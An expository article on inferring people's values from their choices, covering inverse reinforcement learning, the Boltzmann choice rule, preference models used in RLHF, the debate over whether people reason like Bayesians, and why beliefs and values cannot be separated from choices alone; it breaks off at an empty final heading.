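# Inferring human values when people are only approximately Bayesian reasoners

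## How values are inferred from choices

Inferring human values from behaviour means working out what people care about from what they do. Economists do this when they use ticket sales to estimate how much travellers will pay to save an hour. Psychologists study how people infer each other's values, and computer scientists write programs that infer a person's values by watching them perform a task or asking which of two results they prefer. The method is much the same in each field. The researcher models how a person with given values would choose, then looks for the values under which the recorded choices would be least surprising. Psychologists call this inverse planning, and machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. The latter is named after reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

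Inferring people's values from their choices depends on a model of how they choose. The usual model assumes that people pick the option with the highest expected utility, with some randomness. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, note that psychologists have documented violations of expected utility theory since the 1970s. A researcher who uses the wrong model can get an estimate of someone's values that is precise but wrong.

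### Reward functions, policies and planners

A reward function, or utility, assigns each outcome or action a number that represents how much the person values it. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that determines what the person does in each situation. The planner is the decision procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, including any errors the person makes along the way. A learner (a human or program that infers the reward function) can estimate the policy by watching for long enough and counting the person's choices. But the learner cannot observe the reward function or the planner directly, so it has to assume something about the planner to recover the reward function.

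A woman goes out for lunch every day. The noodle bar near her office is always open, and lunch there is worth 1 to her. Going to a café further away is worth u to her if it is open and 0 if it is closed, and she can't tell which until she gets there. Over 100 days she goes to the café 30 times and to the noodle bar 70 times, so her policy appears to be "café with probability 0.3". Her reward function consists of the three values 1, u and 0, and the learner knows all of them except u. Her planner is the mental process by which she decides where to go.

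### The choice rule

The simplest planner always takes the best option. A walker with that planner and settled beliefs would eat in the same place every day unless the two were exactly tied, so a 30–70 split would need some special explanation. Most researchers therefore let the person make mistakes. In the standard version the person is Boltzmann-rational, a name that comes from statistical physics: she chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the rule in essentially this form:

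P(c | r) = exp(β · E[r(c)]) / Σ exp(β · E[r(c′)])

Here r is the reward function, c is the option the person takes, and the sum runs over every option c′ that she could have taken. E[r(c)] is the expected reward of c, the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly her choices depend on expected reward. Suppose there are two options, and the expected reward of one is 0.5 higher. She picks the better option half the time with β = 0, 73 per cent of the time with β = 2, and more than 99 per cent of the time with β = 10. Whenever β is above 0, she is less likely to pick an option the further its expected reward falls below that of the best one.

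The Boltzmann rule uses an exponential partly because the algebra is convenient. Jeon and colleagues also derive the rule by imagining a person who settles for "good enough", so that her choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann rule has the maximum entropy, meaning that it builds in no further regularity. A larger ε gives a smaller β. The derivation justifies the rule when the learner has information about how far people fall short but not about how they do so. It no longer applies when the learner has information that people err in a particular direction.

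With two options the rule reduces to a line that is easier to work with:

ln(P(a) / P(b)) = β · (E[r(a)] − E[r(b)])

The logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in expected reward. Adding the same constant to every reward, or doubling every reward while halving β, therefore has no observable effect. The zero and unit of the reward scale are set by convention. For the walker, a wasted trip to a closed café has a reward of 0 and a bowl of noodles has a reward of 1.

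The rule also needs a list of the options the person chose from. In a comparison, the learner presents two options, so it knows the list. When a person demonstrates a task, such as steering a robot arm around a vase, the learner has to treat the demonstration as a choice among all the movements she could have made. Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may get this list wrong because nobody observes it, and so make worse inferences about reward.

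### Working backwards

To run the rule in reverse, the learner uses Bayes' rule, which combines three probabilities. The prior is how probable each candidate reward function was before any choices came in. The likelihood is how probable the recorded choices would be if that candidate were the true one, and this is where the choice rule enters. The posterior is how probable the candidate is afterwards. For a series of independent choices c₁ to cₙ,

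P(r | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ P(c₁ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r) × P(r)

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to": the learner works out the right-hand side for every candidate and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

For the walker, let p be her own estimate of the chance that the café is open. The expected reward of setting out for it is then pu, against a certain 1 for noodles. Suppose the learner takes p to be 0.9 and β to be 2. The value of u that fits the record best solves

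2(0.9u − 1) = ln(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ −0.85

which gives u ≈ 0.64. On this reading she likes the café about two-thirds as much as the noodle bar, and on the 30 days she went there she was making a small mistake. The posterior adds a margin of error. If every value of u was equally probable beforehand, about 95 per cent of the posterior lies between 0.4 and 0.9. The record is some 113 times as probable under u = 0.64 as under u = 1, so the learner would be fairly confident that she prefers noodles.

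Only the 30 and the 70 came from watching her. The learner supplied everything else:

- She believes on every one of the 100 days that the café is open with probability 0.9, whatever she found on her last visit.
- She multiplies value by probability and compares the results, with no special dislike of a gamble.
- Her errors are random, independent from one day to the next and of a size given by β = 2, with no standing pull towards the place that is nearer or more familiar.
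- She considers both places each day, and considering them costs her nothing.
- The numbers 1, u and 0 take in all that matters to her, the longer walk included, and they do not drift.
- She had no third option, and the learner missed no days.

A thousand days with the same split would narrow the range to roughly 0.57 to 0.72 but still would not test any item on that list. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. Here, u is identifiable once the learner has fixed p and β, but not when all three are unknown, because a single proportion cannot determine three unknowns. Other values of p or β would give a different estimate of u, possibly above 1.

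### From optimal experts to noisy ones

In 1998, Stuart Russell posed for machine learning the problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given its behaviour, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and modelled the problem as a Markov decision process, which specifies the situations an agent can be in, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one situation to another. They then described the full set of reward functions under which a given policy would be optimal.

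The set of reward functions that fit the observed behaviour is very large. It always includes the function that is zero everywhere, because under that function every choice is equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions that make the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This yields an answer, but the preference is a rule of thumb that nothing in the behaviour supports.

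In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir computed a posterior over reward functions instead of looking for a single answer, and they allowed the expert to make mistakes. In their model the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value, meaning the total reward the expert can expect from taking that action now and acting optimally ever after. A parameter α, which plays the same role as β, expresses how much confidence the learner has in the expert. The model still assumes that the expert is trying to maximise his total reward, so he never does anything merely to explore, and that his policy stays the same over time whatever he sees or does. The learner can choose a prior to suit the case, such as one where most situations carry almost no reward or one where a few goals carry a great deal. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the earlier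 algorithm is a special case of theirs, which finds the single most probable reward function under one particular prior when the expert is optimal and his policy is fully known.

In tests on randomly generated problems, their method recovered rewards more accurately than the older algorithm. The experts in those tests were computer programs rather than people, among them one that had not quite finished learning and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

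Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used GPS data from people, covering over 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns, and learned a weight for each count. In their model, the driver makes one noisy choice among whole routes, rather than one at every junction as in Ramachandran and Amir's model. The probability of choosing a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

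The two models differ on a small map where three equally good routes lead from A to B, one by its own road and two by a shared road that later forks. A model with noise in the choice at each junction gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, while a model with noise in the choice among whole routes gives each a third. A learner who uses the junction model may therefore mistake an effect of the street layout for a preference. On journeys held back for testing, the most probable route under the whole-route model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the one the driver took, against 77.3 per cent for the junction model and 72.4 per cent for a model that picks the fastest road. The gain over the junction model is small and shows only better route prediction, since nobody had an independent record of what the drivers valued with which to check the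 weights. A later version of the approach, maximum causal entropy, had become the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning by the time of *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

Psychologists took up the same mathematics as a theory of how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that an onlooker infers a goal like this:

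P(Goal | Actions, Environment) ∝ P(Actions | Goal, Environment) × P(Goal | Environment)

The first term on the right comes from a noisy planner with a parameter β, and the second is the onlooker's prior over goals. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze containing three possible goals. The instructions described the dots as members of an intelligent alien species. At set points the animation stopped and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. A model in which the dot pursues one fixed goal correlated with their ratings at 0.82, and a model in which the dot may occasionally switch goals reached 0.97. A crude rule that uses only the latest step reached 0.96, so it could not be distinguished from inverse planning in most of the mazes. The gap widened a little in a second experiment, where viewers judged which goal the dot had been pursuing earlier on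 its path. The goal-switching model scored 0.95 and the latest-step rule 0.91.

Inferences about values from behaviour depend on whether the model allows goals to change. When Baker and colleagues fitted a model with a fixed goal, the best fit was β = 0.5, which implies a very erratic dot, because the model could account for detours only as noise. When they allowed goals to change, the best β for the same paths rose to 2, because a detour could also reflect a change of goal.

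### Comparing two answers

Demonstrations are slow to collect, and for many tasks nobody can give one. Researchers therefore turned to comparisons, in which a person sees two results and says which is better. The statistical model for this dates from 1952, when Bradley and Terry gave each item i a hidden strength sᵢ and set the probability that a judge prefers i to j at sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ). Strengths have to be positive. If each strength is written as the exponential of a score, sᵢ = exp(rᵢ), the scores can take any value, and the formula becomes

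P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists call it the binary logit. The Elo rating system in chess is closely related and uses the difference between two players' points to predict how often one will beat the other.

The Elo comparison comes from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which applied the model to pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour. Developers of language models now use the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a neural network learns to score answers so that the raters' choices are as probable as possible. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The basic formula implies that the chance of error approaches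 zero as the gap in quality grows, but real raters sometimes make mistakes even when the better option is obvious, so the 2017 paper added a constant chance of error.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) states the premise that people have a hidden reward function that generates their stated preferences, or at least that it is reasonable to model them this way. The learner applies the same equation to the walker's 70 lunches at the noodle bar and a rater's 70 votes for answer A, and draws the same kind of conclusion from both. Developers typically hold β at one value for every rater and every question, which assumes that a tired rater on a hard question is exactly as reliable as a fresh one on an easy question.

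### Two meanings of "Bayesian"

In this literature, "Bayesian" can describe either the learner or the person whose values are being inferred. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it as it observes the person's choices. This is a decision about statistical method, so no fact about human psychology could refute it. Calling the person Bayesian is an empirical claim that she forms her beliefs about the world by Bayes' rule.

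A learner can be Bayesian without the person it observes being Bayesian, and the reverse is also possible. Ramachandran and Amir's learner is Bayesian, but their expert knows how his environment works and is uncertain only about chance outcomes. Baker and colleagues likewise set the dot's beliefs equal to the actual maze. The people in their experiments had the learner's role, inferring the goals of dots whose paths the experimenters had drawn. The correlation of 0.97 between the model's inferences and theirs is therefore evidence about how people interpret behaviour, but not evidence that people behave as the interpretation assumes.

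The empirical claim adds an account of where the walker's beliefs come from. The learner assigned her a belief of 0.9 without modelling how she formed it, but a Bayesian model of cognition would explain this. Suppose she began by treating every rate at which the café might be open, from never to always, as equally probable, and then found it open on each of her first eight visits. Bayes' rule gives a probability of exactly 0.9 that it will be open on the ninth. Such a model combines inference by Bayes' rule with a choice that minimises expected loss, which is reward with the sign reversed. The Boltzmann rule allows errors only in the choice. A low β lets the walker act erratically on her beliefs, but they are still those a perfect reasoner would hold on her evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates the first proposals that people reason in this way to the 1950s, and by 1972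 Kahneman and Tversky were calling their own results "discouraging" for anyone who hoped it was true.

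## How far people reason like Bayesians, and why the evidence is disputed

A blood test for lung cancer shows how people go wrong with Bayes' rule. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 men aged 30 have the disease, and the test is positive for 99.5 per cent of men who have it and 1 per cent of men who don't. Among 1,000 men, about 5 will test positive because they are ill and about 10 will test positive although they are healthy, so a man who tests positive has about a one-in-three chance of having cancer. Bowers and Davis give this example in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) and cite a study in which 95 of 100 doctors answered a problem like this with roughly the test's detection rate, as if the rarity of the disease made no difference.

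Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked students to predict a total from partial information, such as what age a 39-year-old man will live to, or how much a film that has earned $10 million so far will earn in all. For most questions, the answers were close to those of a Bayesian reasoner who knew the real statistics of lifespans and film earnings. Results like these led many psychologists to describe perception, memory and everyday judgement as close to optimal. They would also support a learner's assumption that the walker forms her beliefs about the café by Bayes' rule.

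In 2011, Jones and Love argued that Bayesian models had too few constraints because modellers rarely measured the environment or studied how the mind carries out the computation, according to Hahn's summary in *The Bayesian boom* (2014). They called the extreme version of this approach Bayesian Fundamentalism. In *The imaginary fundamentalists* (2011), Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied that no such school exists, and that Bayesian researchers do study mental algorithms and compare rival models. Bowers and Davis joined the dispute in 2012 with a list of particular models and the changes researchers had made to them.

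### Models adjusted after the results came in

Bowers and Davis make three arguments. First, they say the evidence from psychology is weak because researchers can alter the prior, the likelihood or the utility function until the model fits, and seldom check whether a simpler non-Bayesian model would fit as well. Second, they say the evidence from neuroscience is even weaker, because theorists have shown how groups of neurons could perform Bayesian computations but there is little sign that neurons do so. Third, they object that Bayesian modellers begin with what the mind ought to do, when many of the important constraints on a theory come from biology, evolution and the steps by which the mind processes information. They argue that a theorist who ignores those constraints can present almost any behaviour as optimal, which is why their title refers to "just-so stories", after Kipling's tales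 of how animals got their spots and humps.

One of their cases concerns a prior. People judge a moving object to be slower when its contrast with the background is low, as it is in fog. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this in 2002 as optimal inference from poor evidence, on the assumption that most things in the world move slowly. In the simplest version, the prior over speeds is a bell curve centred on zero with variance τ², and the eye's measurement m has error variance σ². The best estimate of the speed is then

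m · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Fog increases σ², which pulls the estimate towards zero. If the eye registers 50 km/h, the estimate is 40 when σ² is a quarter of τ² and 25 when the two are equal. Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the slow prior. They also added a function linking actual to perceived contrast, solely because it improved the fit. Other researchers then found that low contrast often makes fast objects look faster. Stocker and Simoncelli pointed out in 2006 that a prior that rises again at high speeds would fit that result too.

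In another case, researchers adjusted the utility function. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet they nearly always dive early. Kickers do best with shots into the upper corners but usually shoot low. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie (2009) still assumed that these highly paid athletes choose well. They proposed that a goalkeeper feels worse about a goal if he stood still than if he dived, and that a kicker would rather have his shot saved than miss the net. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable, but object that if goalkeepers had waited, the same method would have shown them to be optimal too, with a utility function that counted only goals.

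The football researchers were doing inverse planning by hand, working backward from goalkeepers' dives to the goals and beliefs behind them. But we can't tell from the dives alone whether a goalkeeper cares about looking active or misjudges the odds.

One Bayesian account of reasoning needed different priors for different tasks. In the Wason task, people see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7 and choose which to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other". The logically correct choice is the A and the 7, because only an A paired with something other than a 2 would break the rule. People often pick the 2 and rarely the 7. Oaksford and Chater showed in 1994 that the A and the 2 are the most informative cards for someone who assumes that As and 2s are rare. But their model fit 65 experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion follows from such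 a rule only if As and 2s were assumed to be fairly common. Oaksford and Chater replied that people treat the rule as a conjecture in one task and as an assertion in the other. That may be right, but they added this explanation in response to the data, and it does not follow from Bayes' rule.

### Selected tasks and selected models

Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, accuse Bayesian researchers of choosing tasks on which people do well. Their main example is a study in which people predicted whether towers of blocks on a screen would fall. A model that combined correct Newtonian physics with slightly blurred vision closely matched their answers. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to a balance beam, where the outcome also depends on weights and distances, and it predicted that people would always be right. But children and many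 untrained adults make systematic errors, such as counting the weights and ignoring how far they are from the pivot. A learner that relied on the tower study would overestimate people's grasp of physics in a closely related task.

The other charge is that researchers choose among models after the fact. Marcus and Davis illustrate it with a 2012 experiment by Frank and Goodman on how people interpret words. A listener sees a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, hears a speaker refer to one of them as "blue", and divides $100 in bets among the three objects. To model the listener, Frank and Goodman first had to model the speaker. They assumed that speakers choose a word with probability proportional to its specificity, which is 1 divided by the number of objects it fits. A speaker who means the blue circle would then say "circle", which fits one object, two-thirds of the time and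 "blue", which fits two, one-third of the time. Combined with a measured prior for which object people tend to talk about, this rule reproduced the listeners' bets almost perfectly.

Marcus and Davis kept everything else the same and changed only the decision rules:

| Speaker's rule | Listener's rule | Bet on blue circle | Bet on blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| in proportion to specificity | in proportion to probability | $57 | $43 |
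| always the most specific word | in proportion to probability | $0 | $100 |
| in proportion to specificity | everything on the likeliest object | $100 | $0 |

A speaker who always uses the most specific word would have said "circle" for the circle, so "blue" can only mean the square. All three rows use Bayes' rule, but their predictions differ widely. Frank and Goodman measured a word's usefulness by the logarithm of its specificity, so their speaker follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, while a speaker who always picks the most specific word has a very large β. By the standards of decision theory, the large β is the rational one, so the value that fitted best was not rational, although Frank and Goodman had presented their speakers as rational.

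The wording of the question may also have produced some of the apparent noise. Frank and Goodman asked speakers to divide $100 between the two words according to how likely they were to use each, which discourages all-or-nothing answers. Marcus and Davis suspect that, if simply asked which word they would use, everyone would have said "circle", instead of the 67 per cent in the experiment.

Even a prior taken from real statistics can be wrong for the question being asked. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's film model assumed that someone is equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its earnings. But blockbusters earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days, so nobody would have heard that it stood at $10 million. Under the published model, the students' predictions were optimal, but Marcus and Davis argue that under a prior that allowed for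 early earnings, the same predictions would be too high.

### The reply, and what each side conceded

*How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, 2012) answered Bowers and Davis by distinguishing a model from a framework. A model has a specific prior, likelihood and utility function for one phenomenon, and an experiment can refute it. A framework, such as the theory of natural selection in biology, is a set of tools for building models. Since no single experiment can refute a framework, researchers keep it if it leads to new predictions that hold up and drop it if its models need constant patching.

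Griffiths and colleagues also denied that Bayesian modellers usually aim to show that people are optimal. They would give that hypothesis a prior probability of zero, because no brain can perform exact Bayesian inference on most realistic problems. Modellers use the ideal solution to explain what a behaviour is for. A Bayesian model describes the problem people are solving without specifying the mechanism, much as aerodynamics explains the shape of wings without describing muscle and bone.

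They agreed that Bayesian models have many degrees of freedom but argued that other models have as many. Someone who builds a neural network chooses its architecture, learning algorithm and training data, whereas a Bayesian has to state the assumptions openly. Hahn adds that a flexible model makes exact predictions once someone sets its parameters. Some Bayesian models have no parameters to set. In one of Hahn's experiments, participants used unreliable witness reports to judge where the police would find a body, and the task itself fixed the prior. She also mentions a well-known Bayesian model of how people sort objects into categories, which did worse than its rivals in direct tests, showing that it could be refuted.

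Bowers and Davis replied in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* They accepted that all models have free parameters and said they had never claimed that Bayesian models have more. They also accepted productivity as the right test for a framework. Griffiths and colleagues had already conceded that anyone who argues that people are optimal at a task needs strong constraints on the model's assumptions. The two sides still disagreed about whether the Bayesian framework passes the productivity test. Bowers and Davis maintained that Bayesians rarely compare their models with serious alternatives, while Griffiths and colleagues had listed several comparisons, including one against seven non-Bayesian models. Bowers and Davis also pointed to papers with "optimal" in the title and doubted that the modest position would have caused as much excitement.

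In *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, Zednik and Jäkel later defended starting from an ideal solution and adjusting it until it fits, provided that the result leads to testable hypotheses about the mechanism. They admit that the adjustments follow no settled principles and that two researchers may reach conflicting explanations.

Defending Bayesian models as a framework gives little help to a learner trying to infer values, because the learner needs a single, fully specified model to compute anything. Both sides agree that, with specific models, adjusting the parts after the fact is a danger. Griffiths and colleagues also say that a Bayesian model's content consists of claims about the problem a person is solving. That problem includes what the person wants, which psychologists usually stipulate but the learner is trying to discover.

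### Three claims that need separating

Critics claim that people violate Bayes' rule, that Bayesian models fit behaviour without predicting it, and that these models describe a problem but not a mechanism. Each claim could be true without the others, and each has different consequences for inferring people's values.

If people violate Bayes' rule, the learner assigns them the wrong beliefs, which biases its estimate of their values in a definite direction, and more data doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the walker has good evidence that the café is open with probability 0.9 but treats the chance as 0.8. From a record of 30 café days in 100, a learner that assumes the walker believes 0.9 infers u ≈ 0.64, when the correct estimate is u ≈ 0.72. The learner can correct this error if the violation is regular and its size is known. But to measure that size, a researcher has to know what the person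 ought to believe, as in the cancer test problem, which states every relevant number.

Critics complain that Bayesian models fit behaviour without predicting it, which could be true even if everyone were a perfect Bayesian. *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011) sketches a proof that all behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality if nothing constrains the prior, likelihood and utility. A good fit to the walker's lunches would then be no reason to trust the fitted value of u, just as the goalkeepers' dives don't prove that they fear looking idle. Independent evidence, such as a direct measure of her beliefs or a successful prediction about a new restaurant, could restore some trust. Critics also need to be careful when combining this complaint with the claim that people violate Bayes' rule, because if the model can fit any behaviour, no behaviour counts as a violation until someone specifies the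 prior, likelihood and utility.

The lack of a mechanism matters because several mechanisms can produce the same answers. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei showed in 2008 that a crude model that uses only two remembered cases could match Griffiths and Tenenbaum's data as well as the Bayesian model did, although later experiments favoured the Bayesian model. Someone who only wants to predict the same behaviour in the same conditions can ignore the difference. But to infer a person's values, a learner has to work out what she would have done if her values had been different, and models that match her actual behaviour equally well may give different predictions for that case.

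Suppose the walker likes the café better than the noodle bar and decides by recalling one past trip to the café, going if it was open that time. If it was open on nine in ten of the trips she remembers, she will go on nine days in ten, whether u is 1.1 or 10. A learner using the Boltzmann rule with p = 0.9 and β = 2 would estimate u at about 2.3 in both cases. Psychologists take this kind of mechanism seriously. Griffiths and colleagues cite work suggesting that people often decide on a single sample from their posterior, which is sensible when further thought would improve the decision too little to justify the effort. That argument is an early example of a resource-rational explanation.

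### Tests against rival accounts

Perception is the best place to look for violations of Bayesian reasoning, because experimenters control the evidence, the probabilities and the payoffs. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) reviewed eight classes of task and found departures from the standard ideal in nearly all of them. When one stimulus is more common than another, people usually shift their answers towards it by less than they should, and they usually adjust even less to unequal payoffs. They tend to decide too slowly when a faster pace would earn more. They are also overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones.

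Group averages can conceal individual biases. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a striped pattern tilted clockwise or anticlockwise, in four sessions of 480 trials each. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person significantly favoured one answer, and these biases were fairly stable from session to session. Opposite biases can cancel out across a group, making it resemble one unbiased observer. A learner that pools people's data to estimate a common planner could therefore wrongly conclude that they are unbiased.

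Rahnev and Denison divide a perceptual decision into likelihood, prior, cost function and decision rule, and record which of these is at fault in each explanation of suboptimal decisions. For instance, people who adjust too little to payoffs may be distorting the probabilities, or they may care about being right as well as about the money. The second explanation attributes a value to them. Rahnev and Denison conclude that general verdicts of "optimal" or "suboptimal" are meaningless, and that researchers should test detailed models of all four components. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (2014) had already taken this approach. It combines three decision rules with the presence or absence of sensory noise, errors about the prior and lapses of attention. This gives 24 possible observers, all of which form a posterior by Bayes' rule but may then misuse it.

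In direct comparisons, Bayesian models have sometimes fit people's responses better than simpler models and sometimes worse. *Deciphering human decision rules in motion discrimination* describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether all the ellipses in a display had the same orientation. The optimal model fit better than models that only compared orientations in pairs. In *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration*, people judged whether line segments were aligned, and a simple linear rule fit better than the Bayesian model. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* re-examined a search task on which earlier studies had found people near optimal. Performance was 18.1 per cent away from optimal on average, and the best model assumed that people follow Bayesian principles but make errors in carrying them out.

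People seem to fall further short of ideal inference when they have more options. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, ran four experiments with more than two possible answers and concluded that people lose most of the sensory information before they reach the decision. A January 2025 study, *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, found that both autistic and non-autistic people take the uncertainty of what they see into account, but miss the ideal decision boundary by more when contrast is low. These experiments are evidence against both flawless Bayesian inference and the idea that people ignore uncertainty. They don't provide a single error size that a system inferring human values could apply across tasks.

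A more demanding test appeared in October 2025. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, a pattern that economists draw as an inverse-S-shaped curve. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, explain the curve in two steps. The brain first encodes a probability p as a noisy signal F(p) + ε, where ε is random error with variance σ². It then decodes the signal by taking the mean of the posterior. The precision of the encoding at p is J(p) = F′(p)²/σ², which is high where F is steep. Away from 0 and 1, and with little noise, the average error in the perceived probability is approximately

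d/dp (1/J(p)) + (1/J(p)) · d/dp (ln prior(p))

The first term pushes estimates away from regions of precise encoding. If the brain encodes probabilities near 0 and 1 most precisely, this term raises estimates of small probabilities and lowers estimates of large ones, which produces the familiar curve. The second term pulls estimates towards probabilities the person has come to expect. A further effect pushes estimates near 0 and 1 inwards, because noise cannot move an estimate below 0 or above 1.

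Tong and colleagues tested the second term by controlling what people expected. Twenty-six participants estimated the proportion of dots of one colour in displays whose proportions clustered around two values, one below a half and one above. A Bayesian model with a flexible prior predicts that estimates will move towards both clusters. The bounded log-odds model, a leading rival, has a single anchor and so cannot produce two points of attraction. Another account, which ties the precision of encoding to the prior, predicts that estimates will move away from the clusters. The participants' estimates moved towards both clusters. The prior that the researchers inferred from these estimates closely matched the distribution they had used, while the encoding stayed most precise near 0 and 1.

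This result answers much of the just-so criticism for that one task. The experimenters set the distribution, which gave them an independent check on the prior, and the rival accounts predicted clearly different errors. The result is weaker evidence against non-Bayesian theories in general, because the account that ties encoding to the prior also uses Bayesian decoding.

The evidence on choices about money is weaker. Tong and colleagues fitted the same framework to gamble prices from 75 people and to 187,150 choices between gambles by 153 people, and it outperformed the alternatives. But they did not manipulate anyone's prior in those tasks, and the best-performing version was the most flexible. To address concerns about flexibility, they tested the models on held-out data and applied a penalty that counts every adjustable point as a parameter (403 in the dot task). They also had to assume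 a form for the utility function to extract probability weights from the prices.

A system inferring people's values can correct a distortion in their reasoning more easily if the distortion follows a consistent rule than if it is arbitrary. In the dot experiment, though, people's priors shifted to fit the new displays within a single session, so a correction measured in one setting may be wrong for someone used to different odds.

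## Telling beliefs apart from values

The estimate u ≈ 0.64 depends on the learner's assumption that the walker thinks the café is open nine days in ten. Suppose instead that she is a pessimist and puts the chance at 0.3. She still goes there on 30 days in 100, and β is still 2, so the equation becomes

2(0.3u − 1) = ln(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ −0.85

which gives u ≈ 1.92. On the first reading, she prefers noodles and sometimes goes to the café by mistake. On the second, she likes the café almost twice as much as the noodle bar but usually stays away because she expects to find it shut. Both readings make a visit exactly 30 per cent likely, so they fit the record equally well.

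Her choices determine the product pu, which is about 0.576, but not p or u separately. Any belief p fits her choices if u = 0.576/p, and she prefers the café whenever p is below 0.576.

### Trading the prior against the loss

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, state the problem in a general form. An observer has to estimate some quantity s, such as how long a tone lasted, from a noisy measurement x. The observer has a prior π(s), a likelihood q(x | s) and a loss function L(s, ŝ), which gives the cost of reporting ŝ when the truth is s. The best report is the ŝ that minimises

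∫ π(s) · q(x | s) · L(s, ŝ) ds

For each possible truth, the observer multiplies its prior probability, its likelihood given the measurement x, and the loss from reporting ŝ if it were true. The integral adds up these products. Dividing by the overall probability of x would turn the product of the first two factors into a posterior but would not change which report has the lowest total.

Now multiply the prior by φ₁(s), the likelihood by φ₂(s) and the loss by φ₃(s). Each multiplier depends only on the true state, and their product is the same positive constant c for every s. Then

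∫ φ₁(s)π(s) · φ₂(s)q(x | s) · φ₃(s)L(s, ŝ) ds = c · ∫ π(s) · q(x | s) · L(s, ŝ) ds

The three multipliers combine into c at every s. Because c does not vary with s, it can move outside the integral, so every possible report has c times its former expected loss. The report with the lowest expected loss is therefore the same as before for every measurement, and an experimenter who sees only the reports cannot tell the two observers apart.

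If the observer's likelihood is a probability distribution, the probabilities of all the measurements that a given state could produce must add up to 1. Multiplying them by φ₂(s) makes them add up to φ₂(s), so φ₂ must be 1 everywhere. Factors can then be moved only between the prior and the loss. For example, a man who carries an umbrella every day may overestimate the chance of rain (his prior) or strongly dislike getting wet (his loss).

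The same algebra works for rewards. These multipliers change the walker's belief from 0.9 to 0.3:

| | Café open | Café closed |
|---|---|---|
| Belief on the first reading | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| φ₁ | 1/3 | 7 |
| New belief | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| φ₃ | 3 | 1/7 |
| New reward for going to the café | 1.92 | 0 |
| New reward for noodles | 3 | 1/7 |

Noodles are now worth 3 when the café is open and 1/7 when it is closed, which averages 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 1. The learner assumed that noodles are worth 1 every day, which has the same average, so it can restore that value without altering any of her choices. Doing so reverses her preference when the café is open, because an open café worth 1.92 beats noodles worth 1 but not noodles worth 3. The exchange between prior and loss changes how much is at stake in a given state compared with others, but it cannot change which option is better in that state, because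 φ₃ is positive. The walker's preference can flip because she chooses before she knows whether the café is open, so her recorded choices don't show what she would do in either state alone.

Experimenters can reduce the ambiguity between beliefs and values. Acerbi and colleagues suggest deriving the likelihood from a theory of sensory noise, taking extra measurements, or assuming that the observer adopts the loss function that the experiment rewards. They found that researchers could recover the slow-speed prior behind the fog illusion fairly reliably. But a learner meant to infer someone's values can't start by assuming the loss function.

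Experiments in which people pick one of two answers have a similar problem. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) shows that if people never make random errors, a continuum of non-Bayesian beliefs leads to the same optimal decisions, so an answer shows only which side of a threshold the belief is on. Random errors help because how often people give each answer depends on how strong their belief is. But researchers can still estimate only the ratio of reward to noise, just as they cannot separate the scale of the walker's rewards from β using her choices.

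### What bets reveal

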